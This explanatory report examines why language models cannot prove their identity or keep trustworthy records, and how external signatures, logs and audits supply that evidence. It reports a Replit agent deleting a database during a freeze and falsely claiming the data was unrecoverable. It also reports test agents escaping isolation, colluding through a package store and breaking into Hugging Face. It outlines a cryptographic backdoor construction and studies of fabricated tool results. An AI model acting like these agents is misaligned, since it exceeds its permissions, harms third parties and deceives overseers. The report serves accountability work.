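# Why language models cannot authenticate themselves or keep their own audit trail, and how external verification is added

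## What a language model stores, and what authentication and auditability require

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Many companies now run such models as agents that can edit code, answer customers or pay bills. Ordinary software calls the model in a loop, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and feeds the results back in. When an agent acts for someone, other people may later need to settle who acted, on whose authority, and what happened. In computer security, these are questions of authentication, which establishes that a person, program or message is genuine, and auditability, which means that an outsider can reconstruct events from records and has good reason to trust those records.

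A language model cannot authenticate itself or keep its own audit trail. It holds no secret that could prove which model it is, and running it leaves no record in the model. Proof of identity and trustworthy records have to come from a verification layer outside the model, made up of credentials, logs and proofs that an outsider can check without trusting the model.

### A fixed function from text to text

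Training a model adjusts its weights, usually many billions of numbers. The weights stay fixed after training, and together with the model's code they define a function. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) likewise defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. Every customer gets the same function until the provider, the party that runs the model and sells its outputs, installs different weights.

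Nearly all current language models are transformers, and they produce text in small steps. A preliminary program cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The transformer converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention mixes in information from the preceding tokens, and further arithmetic with the weights transforms the result. The last layer yields a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

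p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice is. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at *T* = 1 would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software running the model draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and applies the function again to the longer text. An answer of a thousand tokens takes roughly a thousand rounds.

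No step in this procedure changes the weights, so a copy of a model that has just approved a payment is identical to a copy that has never run. While generating, the server keeps intermediate results in memory to avoid repeating the arithmetic, but it computes these from the text and eventually discards them. The random draws are also lost unless somebody records them, so a second run on the same input may produce a different answer.

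Everything particular to a situation therefore has to reach the model through its context window, the text it can process at once. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026. That is enough for several long novels. The model starts from nothing with each request, and a chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because software sends it again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, describes the service as stateless by default, meaning that the caller sends the full history with every request. The caller may also write the model's earlier replies itself, so a program can present a model with a conversation in which "the assistant" has already agreed to something, and the model will continue from there. A feature in beta lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation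 between requests, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request, and the servers delete it within an hour of its last use.

### The harness, and how text becomes an action

The harness is the ordinary software that builds the model's input, runs the actions it requests and stores the transcripts. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes that without a harness, a model cannot edit files or retain anything from the previous day's session. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) gives a stricter definition with four necessary parts: a loop that alternates between the model and its environment, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the context window, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Macedo tests the definition by removing one part at a time. Without the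 loop, the system answers once and stops. Without the controls, the system still acts, but no one can tell whether it did what it reported.

The harness also stores an agent's memory. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work, writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Any program with permission to write in that folder can edit the file. The file is a fuller record than the one the model receives. When the context window fills up, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which programmers call compaction, and early instructions may be lost. If an agent hands part of its work to a subagent, a second model session with its own context window, it gets back only a summary of that work. The harness also inserts messages that the user never sent, which Anthropic's glossary for Claude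 Code calls "system reminders".

An invented example shows how generated text leads to a real event. A company pays its suppliers through a purchasing agent bought from a software vendor. The vendor runs the harness on its own servers, which makes it the agent's operator. The company is the principal, the party on whose authority the agent acts. The harness sends requests to a model provider, and the company's bank makes the payments. One morning, a supplier's invoice for 48,000 euros arrives by email.

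1. The harness extracts the text of the invoice and places it in the context window, along with the agent's standing instructions and a description of a payment tool that takes an amount and an account number.
2. The model generates tokens that form a structured request: the name of the tool, the amount, and an account number. So far nothing has happened outside the provider's servers.
3. The harness reads the request, compares it with whatever limits the vendor has set, and sends a payment order to the bank, using credentials that the harness holds.
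4. The bank checks the credentials, moves the money and returns a confirmation.
5. The harness adds the confirmation to the conversation and calls the model again, and the model generates a sentence reporting that the invoice is paid.

The money goes to the wrong account.

Real systems divide the work in the same way. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a model "never runs anything on its own"; it emits a request, and other code performs the operation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange for OpenAI's models. With both companies' models, that code is usually part of the application, but Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, so the provider, rather than the operator, has the first record of those actions. OpenAI also advises programmers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. The vendor in the example let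 the model supply the account number. If the vendor's code had taken it from the company's register of suppliers instead, no output of the model could have redirected the money.

The bank receives only an order with valid credentials, and the order would look the same if a different model, or a person at the vendor's keyboard, had written it. The agent's final report that the invoice is paid is generated text like the rest of its output. Macedo treats reporting a success that never happened as the characteristic failure a harness has to guard against.

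### What the parties would have to establish

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking the public how organisations should identify, authorise and audit agents, and ensure non-repudiation of their actions. These terms have settled meanings in computer security, but some are harder to apply to language models.

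Authentication can apply to a model, a running agent or an output, and authenticating one does not authenticate the others. Authenticating a model means establishing that particular weights were in use, such as those of the version the vendor agreed to supply. Authenticating an agent means establishing which process is acting, for example that the one asking the bank for a transfer is the company's purchasing agent and not a copy started by someone else. Authenticating an output means tying a text, such as the payment request, to its source. A single set of weights may serve thousands of agents at once, so identifying the model does not identify the agent. An agent's model can also change partway through a job, and Claude Code users can switch models with a single command. Nor do the weights alone determine how an agent behaves. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* notes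 that developers now train leading models with specific harnesses in the loop, and it counts the harness as part of the agent's effective behaviour.

NIST's *integrity* entry defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2025) uses the word more broadly, to include whether data was accurate when collected and whether anything important is missing. The broader sense matters for logs because a log file may contain exactly the bytes that the harness wrote and still omit a payment that the harness never recorded. Showing that a log is complete, meaning that every relevant action reached it, therefore requires separate evidence from showing that it is unaltered.

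Non-repudiation means that a party cannot credibly deny something it did. IEEE's *Non-repudiation* explains that the evidence has to persuade a third party who was not present and who trusts neither side. This is harder than convincing the other party, since the bank may be quite certain that an order came from the vendor's harness and still be unable to show this to a judge. The definition in NIST's *non-repudiation* entry is also limited, because it traces data only to whoever possesses a certain secret key, who could be the rightful owner or a thief.

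An audit trail collects such evidence over time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines one for language models as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people who approved them. In their example, a bank's mortgage chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable loan. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was answering, which prompt templates and sampling settings were active, who approved the deployment, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. They write that in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, engineering logs and email threads. Their framework focuses on decisions made over a model's lifetime, but a dispute over a single payment also requires a record of each input, tool call and result.

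### Hashes, message authentication codes and digital signatures

Most of the mechanisms that can supply this evidence use a few cryptographic tools. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint of data. The widely used SHA-256 function turns an input of any length into 64 hexadecimal digits. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No one has published a way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so a company that records an invoice's fingerprint in March can tell in June whether the file has changed. But computing a hash requires no secret, so someone who alters the invoice can compute the new fingerprint too. If that person can also replace the company's record, the alteration will go unnoticed.

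A message authentication code adds a secret key that the sender and the receiver share. Suppose the harness and the bank have agreed on the secret numbers 5 and 7. To protect the figure 48, for 48,000 euros, the harness computes 5 × 48 + 7 = 247, divides by 101, and sends the remainder, 45, as a tag. The bank repeats the calculation and checks that it also gets 45. A thief who changes the figure to 84 needs the tag 23, and without the secret numbers has one chance in 101 of guessing it. Real codes use far larger numbers, and a pair of secrets used in this way is safe for only one message. If the harness and the bank later disagree about what was sent, a judge cannot tell from the message and the tag which of them wrote it, because the bank also knows 5 and 7 and could have written 84 and computed the tag 23 itself.

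Digital signatures remove this difficulty by using two keys. The owner keeps one secret for signing and publishes the other for checking. In a toy version of RSA, a long-established signature method, the vendor publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a document whose fingerprint is 4, the vendor raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the document's fingerprint. If someone substitutes a document with the fingerprint 5, the check fails. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secret 7 by noticing that 33 is 3 × 11, so commonly used RSA keys have more than six hundred digits.

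Only the holder of the secret key can sign, so a third party can use a signature to settle a dispute. According to the definitions in NIST's *digital signature* entry, a properly implemented signature authenticates the origin of data, protects its integrity and supports non-repudiation. Two of the definitions, from NIST SP 800-152 and SP 800-57 Part 1, also require a supporting infrastructure and policy. Somebody has to vouch that the published key is the vendor's, and withdraw it if the secret key leaks. A signature covers only the bytes, so an order to pay the wrong account can still be properly signed.

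### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A tamper-evident record is one that people can't alter without leaving a detectable sign, like the broken seal on a medicine bottle. This is the realistic goal for computer logs. They can't be tamper-proof, meaning impossible to alter, because whoever administers a machine can overwrite or delete the files on it. But if someone else already holds a fingerprint of the log, the administrator can't change the log without creating a mismatch. The mismatch shows that the log is unreliable but doesn't restore the original text, which may never be recovered.

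In descriptions of logging products, "immutable" usually means only that tampering can be detected. Ojewale and colleagues list immutability among the properties of a good audit trail, but define it as entries being tamper-evident or read-only, and an administrator can generally reverse a read-only setting. Even blockchains, which have the strongest reputation for permanence, can be changed. In its *blockchain* entry, NIST describes the ledger as tamper-evident because of the cryptographic links between blocks, and older blocks as more difficult to modify as later ones accumulate. The members of the consortium behind a private blockchain can still agree to replace part of it. The achievable aim is therefore tamper evidence, with the reference fingerprints held by someone other than the log's operator, although the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Shaping the future of AI security*, summarises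 one of NIST's questions as how agents can log their actions in "tamper-proof" ways.

Someone also has to compare a log with its fingerprints, or its owner can rewrite it undetected. Structures such as Merkle trees make the comparison efficient enough to perform often.

### The disputed payment

Some weeks after the transfer, the real supplier asks for its 48,000 euros. The company says that the correct account was in its supplier register and that the agent had instructions to use it. The vendor produces a transcript in which the model outputs a payment request for the wrong account, and blames the model. The provider answers that the vendor's harness assembled the entire input, that the transcript is a file the vendor keeps, and that the input may have gone to another company's model. The bank points out that it received an order with valid credentials and carried it out.

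All of them may be sincere, because what each can see fits several explanations. A fraudster may have changed the account number on the invoice before it arrived. An attachment may have contained hidden instructions aimed at the agent (prompt injection). Compaction may have dropped the rule about the supplier register. The model may have output the right account, and a fault in the harness swapped in another supplier's. Or an employee of the vendor may have edited the transcript afterwards. The parties can immediately rule out almost nothing except a single mistyped digit, which the check digits in a European account number would have caught.

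The dispute comes down to these questions:

- Why can the parties not simply ask the model which model it is and what it did?
- How much can an investigator establish from the records that the agent's own software kept?
- Which facts need proof, and at which points between the invoice and the bank should someone have recorded them?
- Which agent sent the order, and who had authorised it to spend 48,000 euros?
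- Has anyone changed, removed or left out entries in the log?
- Did the model named in the contract produce the payment request, or did another?
- Can anyone prove that this model, given this input, really computed this output?
- Once a message or document has left the system that generated it, what still ties it to its source?
- Will the evidence survive, and still convince a court, several years from now, and what does the law require the parties to keep?

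## Why a model cannot prove who it is or what it did

The easiest way for the company's lawyer to investigate the misdirected payment would be to open a session and ask the model which model it is and which account number it put into the payment request. The lawyer would probably get fluent answers, but they would not be strong evidence against a vendor, a provider and a bank that all deny responsibility. The model has no secret it can use to sign a statement, and its answers come from its training and from whatever text the lawyer or the vendor supplies.

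### Why a model cannot keep its own key

A digital signature shows that the signer had the secret key. To show which model produced a text, the signature would have to be made with a key that only that model has. A model can draw only on its weights and its context window, so the key would have to be in one of them.

A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file also copies any key trained into it. If an open-weight model contained a key, everyone who downloaded the weights could sign as the model. A closed model's weights stay on the provider's servers, so fewer people could get the key, but those people could sign without using the model. In the toy signature scheme described earlier, anyone who knows the secret number 7 can produce valid signatures with a pocket calculator, and they look exactly like signatures computed by a model. A signature made with a key in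 the weights therefore identifies at most the provider, which could have signed with an ordinary key instead.

Scrambling the key so that nobody could extract it from the weights would not help much, because a thief could still run the stolen network and have it sign. Without stealing anything, a dishonest reseller could pass the customer's identity check to the genuine model, return its signature, and use a cheaper model for the rest of the work.

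Even more parties have access to a key in the context window. The harness puts it there, so the operator knows it. The provider's servers process it, the transcript file probably contains it, and hidden instructions in an email attachment might get the model to print it. In the payment example, the harness kept the bank credentials out of the model's input, which is safer, but the credentials then authenticate the harness and not the model.

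One objection is that neural networks can do cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to hide a signature check inside a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories such as "grant the loan" and "refuse the loan". Their construction has three steps:

1. The attacker generates a secret signing key and a matching public key, and builds a circuit that checks signatures against the public key into the network, beside the original classifier.
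2. The altered network treats every input as a message followed by a possible signature. An ordinary input contains no valid signature, so the check fails and the classifier's normal answer comes out.
3. To get a loan approved, the attacker alters an application so that one part of it becomes a valid signature on the rest. The check succeeds, and the network outputs the answer that the attacker chose.

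*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the attacker can do this to any classifier without retraining it. Valid message-signature pairs are so rare that a tester who can only submit inputs has practically no chance of finding one. Even someone who has seen inputs that trigger the backdoor cannot make new ones, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

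This works because the network contains only the public key. If the secret key were in the weights, anyone who inspected them could find it and trigger the backdoor. A network can check other people's signatures without a secret, but to authenticate itself it would have to sign with a secret key, which anyone who has its weights could copy. A more capable model would face the same limit. For ordinary programs, engineers often put the key in a separate device that signs on request and never releases the key. An agent can use such a device too, but the signature authenticates the device, and someone still has to establish which model was connected to it.

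### Learned answers to "which model are you?"

It is not obvious what a correct answer to this question would be. A hash can identify a set of weights exactly, but the hash and the model's behaviour can change independently. Providers often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, which changes the hash but leaves most answers the same. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, also changes the hash and may change the behaviour slightly or drastically. A new system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context window, can change the behaviour while the weights and their hash stay the same.

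*CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) reports this last effect in a test that identifies models by their answers to multiple-choice questions. When asked to choose a museum exhibit, the model MiniMax-M3 chose dinosaurs most often, in 24 of 51 runs. When the question came up during a flight-search task, nine of ten answers concerned space. OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, adds a notice to the prompt saying that external content is untrusted. Under OpenClaw, the test recognised Claude Sonnet 5 from one set of ten answers 67% of the time, compared with 90% to 100% under three other agent programs.

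A model also cannot look up its own name. When asked, it draws on patterns in the training text, examples the developer added to teach it a name, or the system prompt. Web pages contain many conversations in which an AI introduces itself as ChatGPT, so a model that hasn't been trained to give its own name may well call itself ChatGPT too.

In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, an early systematic study, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its identity, origin and abilities, stopping at the first false claim. Seven models, or 26%, made one, most often by naming the wrong creator. Because the confused models' writing differed statistically, Li and colleagues concluded that the errors came from hallucination rather than from one company reusing another's model. The comparison does not quite support this, because a model trained on another model's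 conversations could pick up its name and still write differently. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, had appeared in earlier conversations to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer. By the time of the study, it answered every identity question with the same self-introduction naming iFlytek, so a developer can evidently change a model's answer about its origin when that answer becomes embarrassing.

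Later results vary with the models and the questions. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that generate reasoning before they answer. The models named the right model family in all but six of 320 trials, but never the exact model. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) made the task harder by embedding the question in stories, puzzles and pictures. It ran up to 12 prompts ten times each on 16 models. A second model pressed for an answer with up to three follow-up questions, and another judged the conversation. Depending on the model tested, 0% to 82% of conversations ended with it claiming a false identity in the first person. Between successive versions of two Chinese model families, the rate fell from 61% to 11% for Kimi and from 74% to 14% for Qwen. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers strengthened the training on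 identity, but did not test this. Their prompts were meant to cause errors, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

Yan and colleagues simply asked "What model are you?", ten times each, of 25 models current in late 2026.

| Answer | Responses (of 250) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 20 | 8.0% |
| Right generation or series | 32 | 12.8% |
| Right company or family only | 109 | 43.6% |
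| Wrong model from the right company | 26 | 10.4% |
| Model from a different company | 63 | 25.2% |

All 20 exact answers came from two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax-M3. Asked ten times each, Claude Sonnet 5 always answered "GPT-5" and DeepSeek-V4-Flash always answered "gpt-4o-mini", so repeating the question would not have exposed the error. Yan and colleagues scored the answers against the model name in each request, but that name doesn't prove which model answered either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes resold services whose outputs match a different model from the one they advertise.

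Even a correct answer is weak evidence. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a service runs model A, as promised, or a cheaper model B. By Bayes' rule, the answer "I am A" changes the odds as follows:

new odds of A = old odds of A × P("I am A" | model A) / P("I am A" | model B)

If the operator of model B writes A's name into the system prompt, B will nearly always say it is A. The fraction is then at most about 1, so the answer does not raise the odds that the model is A. For Claude Sonnet 5, the answer could even lower the odds, because the model never gave its own name in the tests by Yan and colleagues. Another model prompted to give that name would have passed more often than the real one.

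Outsiders can identify a model much more reliably than it can identify itself. The *CAPTA* test used ten multiple-choice questions to pick the right model out of 25 in 99% of trials. A model's weights leave a recognisable pattern in its choices, but recognising it requires an outsider to compare samples from many models.

### Memory that someone else supplies

The lawyer also asked about the account number. If the session contains only the question, the model can at best reply that it has no record. If the vendor supplies the transcript, the model can read the number from it. But if a vendor employee has changed the number in the file, the model will give the changed number just as confidently.

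Information theory gives this a precise form. Let *E* be what happened, *X* the text that the vendor supplies, and *A* the model's answer. Training finished before the payment, so the weights contain no trace of it, and *A* can depend on *E* only through *X*. For any such chain, a theorem called the data-processing inequality holds:

I(E; A) ≤ I(E; X)

Here *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The lawyer can therefore learn no more about the payment from the answer than from the transcript. The model may still help, for example by flagging that the account number differs from the one in the supplier register, but a patient human could find the same discrepancy in the file.

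Anthropic asks programmers to return the model's earlier replies unchanged when they continue a conversation, but programmers can still write those replies themselves.

Memory that persists between sessions makes an agent more useful but hardly more credible, because the operator controls it and an attacker who gets text into the context window may be able to plant a false note. Retraining the model every night on the day's events would have a similar problem, since whoever ran the training would choose the events. If the model signed its notes, the signing key would still have to be stored somewhere, and anyone with access to it could sign false notes.

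A copy held by another party is more valuable. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a proposal submitted to the body that standardises internet protocols, describes how each agent can send its audit records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. If the vendor's agent had sent the bank a record of the payment request at the time, the vendor could not have altered the bank's copy later. This protection comes from the bank holding the copy, and would be the same whatever kind of software sent it.

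Rerunning the model on the preserved input would not settle the matter either, because the output can vary from run to run and the provider may have retired the model by then.

### Invented actions

A model can misreport what happened during a job even while the job is running and the relevant events are still in its context window. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested this with 1,024 tasks in which the model had to call a tool, such as a lookup in a company's internal system, and the tool always returned something unusable. An honest response would say that the lookup had failed. Under a typical system prompt, 14.1% of responses either stated a value that the tool had not supplied or declined to answer by citing an invented policy or limitation. With the prompt that comes with CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents, the figure was 24.7%.

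Adding one sentence to the prompt, which required the model to state whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering, reduced the rate to 0.87%. Such a large improvement from so little work suggests that many of these false reports come from careless design. However, the model generates the status line too, and at that rate about nine of every thousand failed lookups would still end in a false account. If other software logged the tool's actual response, the log would show the failure every time.

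The harness can also lead a model to report invented results. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs of 13 models, several of them from 2024, that had ended in a wrong answer. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of these runs contained fabricated tool use. In nearly all of the 469 failed runs of commercial models where no tool had run, the model had written both a tool request and a final answer in one response. The harness checked for a final answer first and ended the run before carrying out the request, so the answer stated a result that the model had only predicted. One model made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness, but in 93.5% through the interface designed for it.

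Models also make tool calls based on false assumptions about the system they are working on. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one such call in 43.9% of 4,398 runs by coding agents, and in 32.3% of the runs that solved the task. These calls are mistaken requests, not false reports, but an investigator who treats a request as a description of the system may still be misled, even when the agent solved the task.

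### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Many current models generate a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. It resembles the explanation an investigator wants, and researchers have tested whether it gives the real causes of the answer. In a common design, they ask a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different option. When the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

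A model's stated reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used planted hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning passages. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. It also cites evidence that models trained to reason are considerably more faithful in this respect than other models.

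*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the usual interpretation, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also argues that a mention does not show that the hint influenced the answer, since the model may bring it up only while checking an answer it has already reached. The experiments used small models, with three to eight billion weights, but the distinction between an incomplete explanation and a false one seems right.

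However, an incomplete record of the model's reasoning is enough to mislead an audit. Suppose hidden instructions in an attachment caused the model to use the fraudster's account number. The record might correctly cover the amount, the due date and the supplier's name but never mention the attachment. An investigator who relied on it would look for the fault in the wrong place.

Reasoning text may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

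### Introspection, and reading a model from outside

Some experiments suggest that models have limited access to their own internal states, which consist of activations, the lists of numbers that the layers compute. Researchers find the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, add it artificially during a run, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. The visible text contains no clue, so a correct answer has to depend on the internal change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used this method on Anthropic's models and found that they could answer correctly in some circumstances. In one case, after researchers injected the pattern for text in capital letters, the model described an "overly intense, high-volume concept". The paper warns that the setting is unnatural and that the results may not carry over to normal use.

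Follow-up studies show that the ability is inconsistent. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) counts a model as aware only if it reports an injection more often when there was one than when there was none. Of 500 concepts, 258 had a detection rate below 32%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not the researchers had injected anything. When they added an explanation of how a model might gain access to its earlier states, detection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%. The model already had information about the injection but did not report it when asked a plain question.

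*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires a genuine introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a change in the state would change the report. That influence must stay inside the model rather than pass through text the model has already written, and the report must arise from a representation of the state itself. The study found evidence of such a causal link by altering internal states while holding the visible text constant, a test that an investigator with only a transcript cannot run. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed. It cites a study in which models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

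Better introspection would not help much with an old payment, because the activations behind the payment request disappeared soon after the run. A new session would compute new activations from whatever text the vendor supplied.

People with access to a model's internals can examine them without relying on what the model says about itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A good reconstruction means the description must have preserved much of the information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The researchers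 confirmed the finding by other means, which was necessary because the training rewards good reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions.

Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but according to Lindsey these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Using them in a dispute would also require the model's weights, which for a closed model usually only the provider has, and a trustworthy copy of the original input.

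### Why people's identity papers are not a complete answer

People cannot fully prove who they are or what they did on their own word either. A bank does not accept a customer's word for his identity, memories are unreliable, and people often misjudge why they acted. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that privileged access to inner states is an open question for humans too. Societies therefore use passports, account books and auditors. On this view, models need the same kinds of checks and pose no special problem.

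The comparison supports external verification, but it understates how much a model differs from a human clerk. A passport works because it ties a name to one body that is hard to copy and can be in only one place. A clerk can also keep a PIN in her head, where her employer cannot read it. If somebody alters the ledger, she may remember the original entry and dispute the change. Her memory may be poor, but it is separate evidence, whereas a model's account of a past payment comes from the disputed file itself.

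Ojewale and colleagues write that accountability requires identifiable actors, some way to question them, records, and the possibility of consequences. A set of model weights can't be penalized the way a clerk can be fired or imprisoned, so an agent's credentials have to be traceable to a person or company that can bear the consequences.

Firms have long tried to prevent the person who makes payments from also keeping the books, and Kühlewind and Birkholz apply the same rule to agents. They write that an agent's own records can be useful but cannot by themselves give a third party non-repudiation. They therefore want an independent service to keep the audit records, and the bank, or any other service the agent uses, to record each request as it arrived, not as the agent described it. Running the recorder on the same machine as the agent is simpler but makes collusion easier, so in that case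 they would also register the records with an outside log. Their design still fails if all the parties collude or if the bank refuses to record what it received.

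## What investigators could establish from agents' own records

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells online programming tools. According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent deleted the application's live database although he had ordered a freeze on changes. When he asked about it, the agent confirmed the deletion, said it had "panicked", and told him he could not get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, which restored the data.

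The agent described the deletion correctly but was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, and it stated both claims with the same confidence. Lemkin could identify the false claim only because Replit had kept older versions of the database that the agent had not destroyed. No record could show whether the agent's word "panicked" described anything real.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A year later, investigators had to work out what more than a thousand agents had done. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. The tasks came from ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But many tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one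 another in a shared store of software packages, and they reached the internet through the same store.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents then used login credentials they had found on the public web to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they ran code on 41 of the company's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

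OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI provided and operated these agents and kept nearly all the records.

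### Two records that could check each other

The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. Each transcript contained one agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, and often ran to millions of tokens. METR reassembled more than 70,000 messages and files from the board's 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files.

METR had both the message board and the agents' transcripts, so it could test whether transcripts were missing. It drew messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 15 messages about the attack, METR could trace only three to an author in that set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

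OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts that it selected by searching for the board's address. Some of these were also in the first set. This time METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact tool call that had posted them and six more to a likely author. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's traffic in the week of the attack.

Without the board, the investigators might have thought the first 285 transcripts covered most of what happened. But the test could not reveal an agent that never posted on the board and whose transcript was missing. METR found agents exchanging files through outside services, though its scans suggested that this was a small part of the communication.

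Most transcripts also had gaps. Sometimes an agent's workspace reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript along with the agent's context. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from one agent during such a lost stretch. In its later reasoning, the agent remarked on messages it had evidently written but did not remember sending. METR estimates that resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Other transcripts ended early, and METR estimates that the transcripts it has cover a bit over 90% of activity on the board.

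### Reconstructing the time of each action

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for single actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not recover those times with the time and computing power available. So METR looked for points where the real time appeared in a transcript, such as in a web server's reply, and spaced the steps between them evenly. If a transcript showed 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, step 110 would be assigned 14:05, even if one slow command had taken nine of the ten minutes.

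METR tested the method by hiding about 139,000 of the known times, one at a time, and predicting each from its neighbours. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the known time, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. Because known times tend to cluster, the test is a weak check on the method's accuracy in stretches where they are rare.

OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. METR already knew the times of ten, and these matched within seconds. METR had only estimated the times of the other ten, and those estimates were right to within a few minutes. Ten estimates is a small sample, because even if one in five of all the estimates were badly wrong, a random ten would include no bad ones about one time in nine.

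The results closely match OpenAI's timeline. METR puts the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 9:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI puts it at 9:41. METR places the first commands that agents executed on Hugging Face's systems at about 16:00 on 11 July, and OpenAI places them at 16:07. The two timelines are not fully independent, because METR's work informed OpenAI's report. They differ on what the agent found on 10 July, with METR mentioning two working credentials and OpenAI mentioning 14.

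Timing errors of a few minutes hardly affect the broad account of the attack, but they can change who appears to have acted first. In METR's data, one apparent act of tampering is dated before the message board existed. METR thinks this is a mistake caused by a wrong time, a misordered transcript or a misreading, but it could not determine which.

### What METR had to take on trust

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. METR could do little more to check this, because it had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could only request data. It also relied on OpenAI's word about the weeks before the attack. Agents had built an earlier message board in the same package store, and OpenAI erased the board on 6 July when it replaced the store after a security breach. METR saw only one transcript from before that date, and OpenAI assured it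 that no critical step was missing from the period in between.

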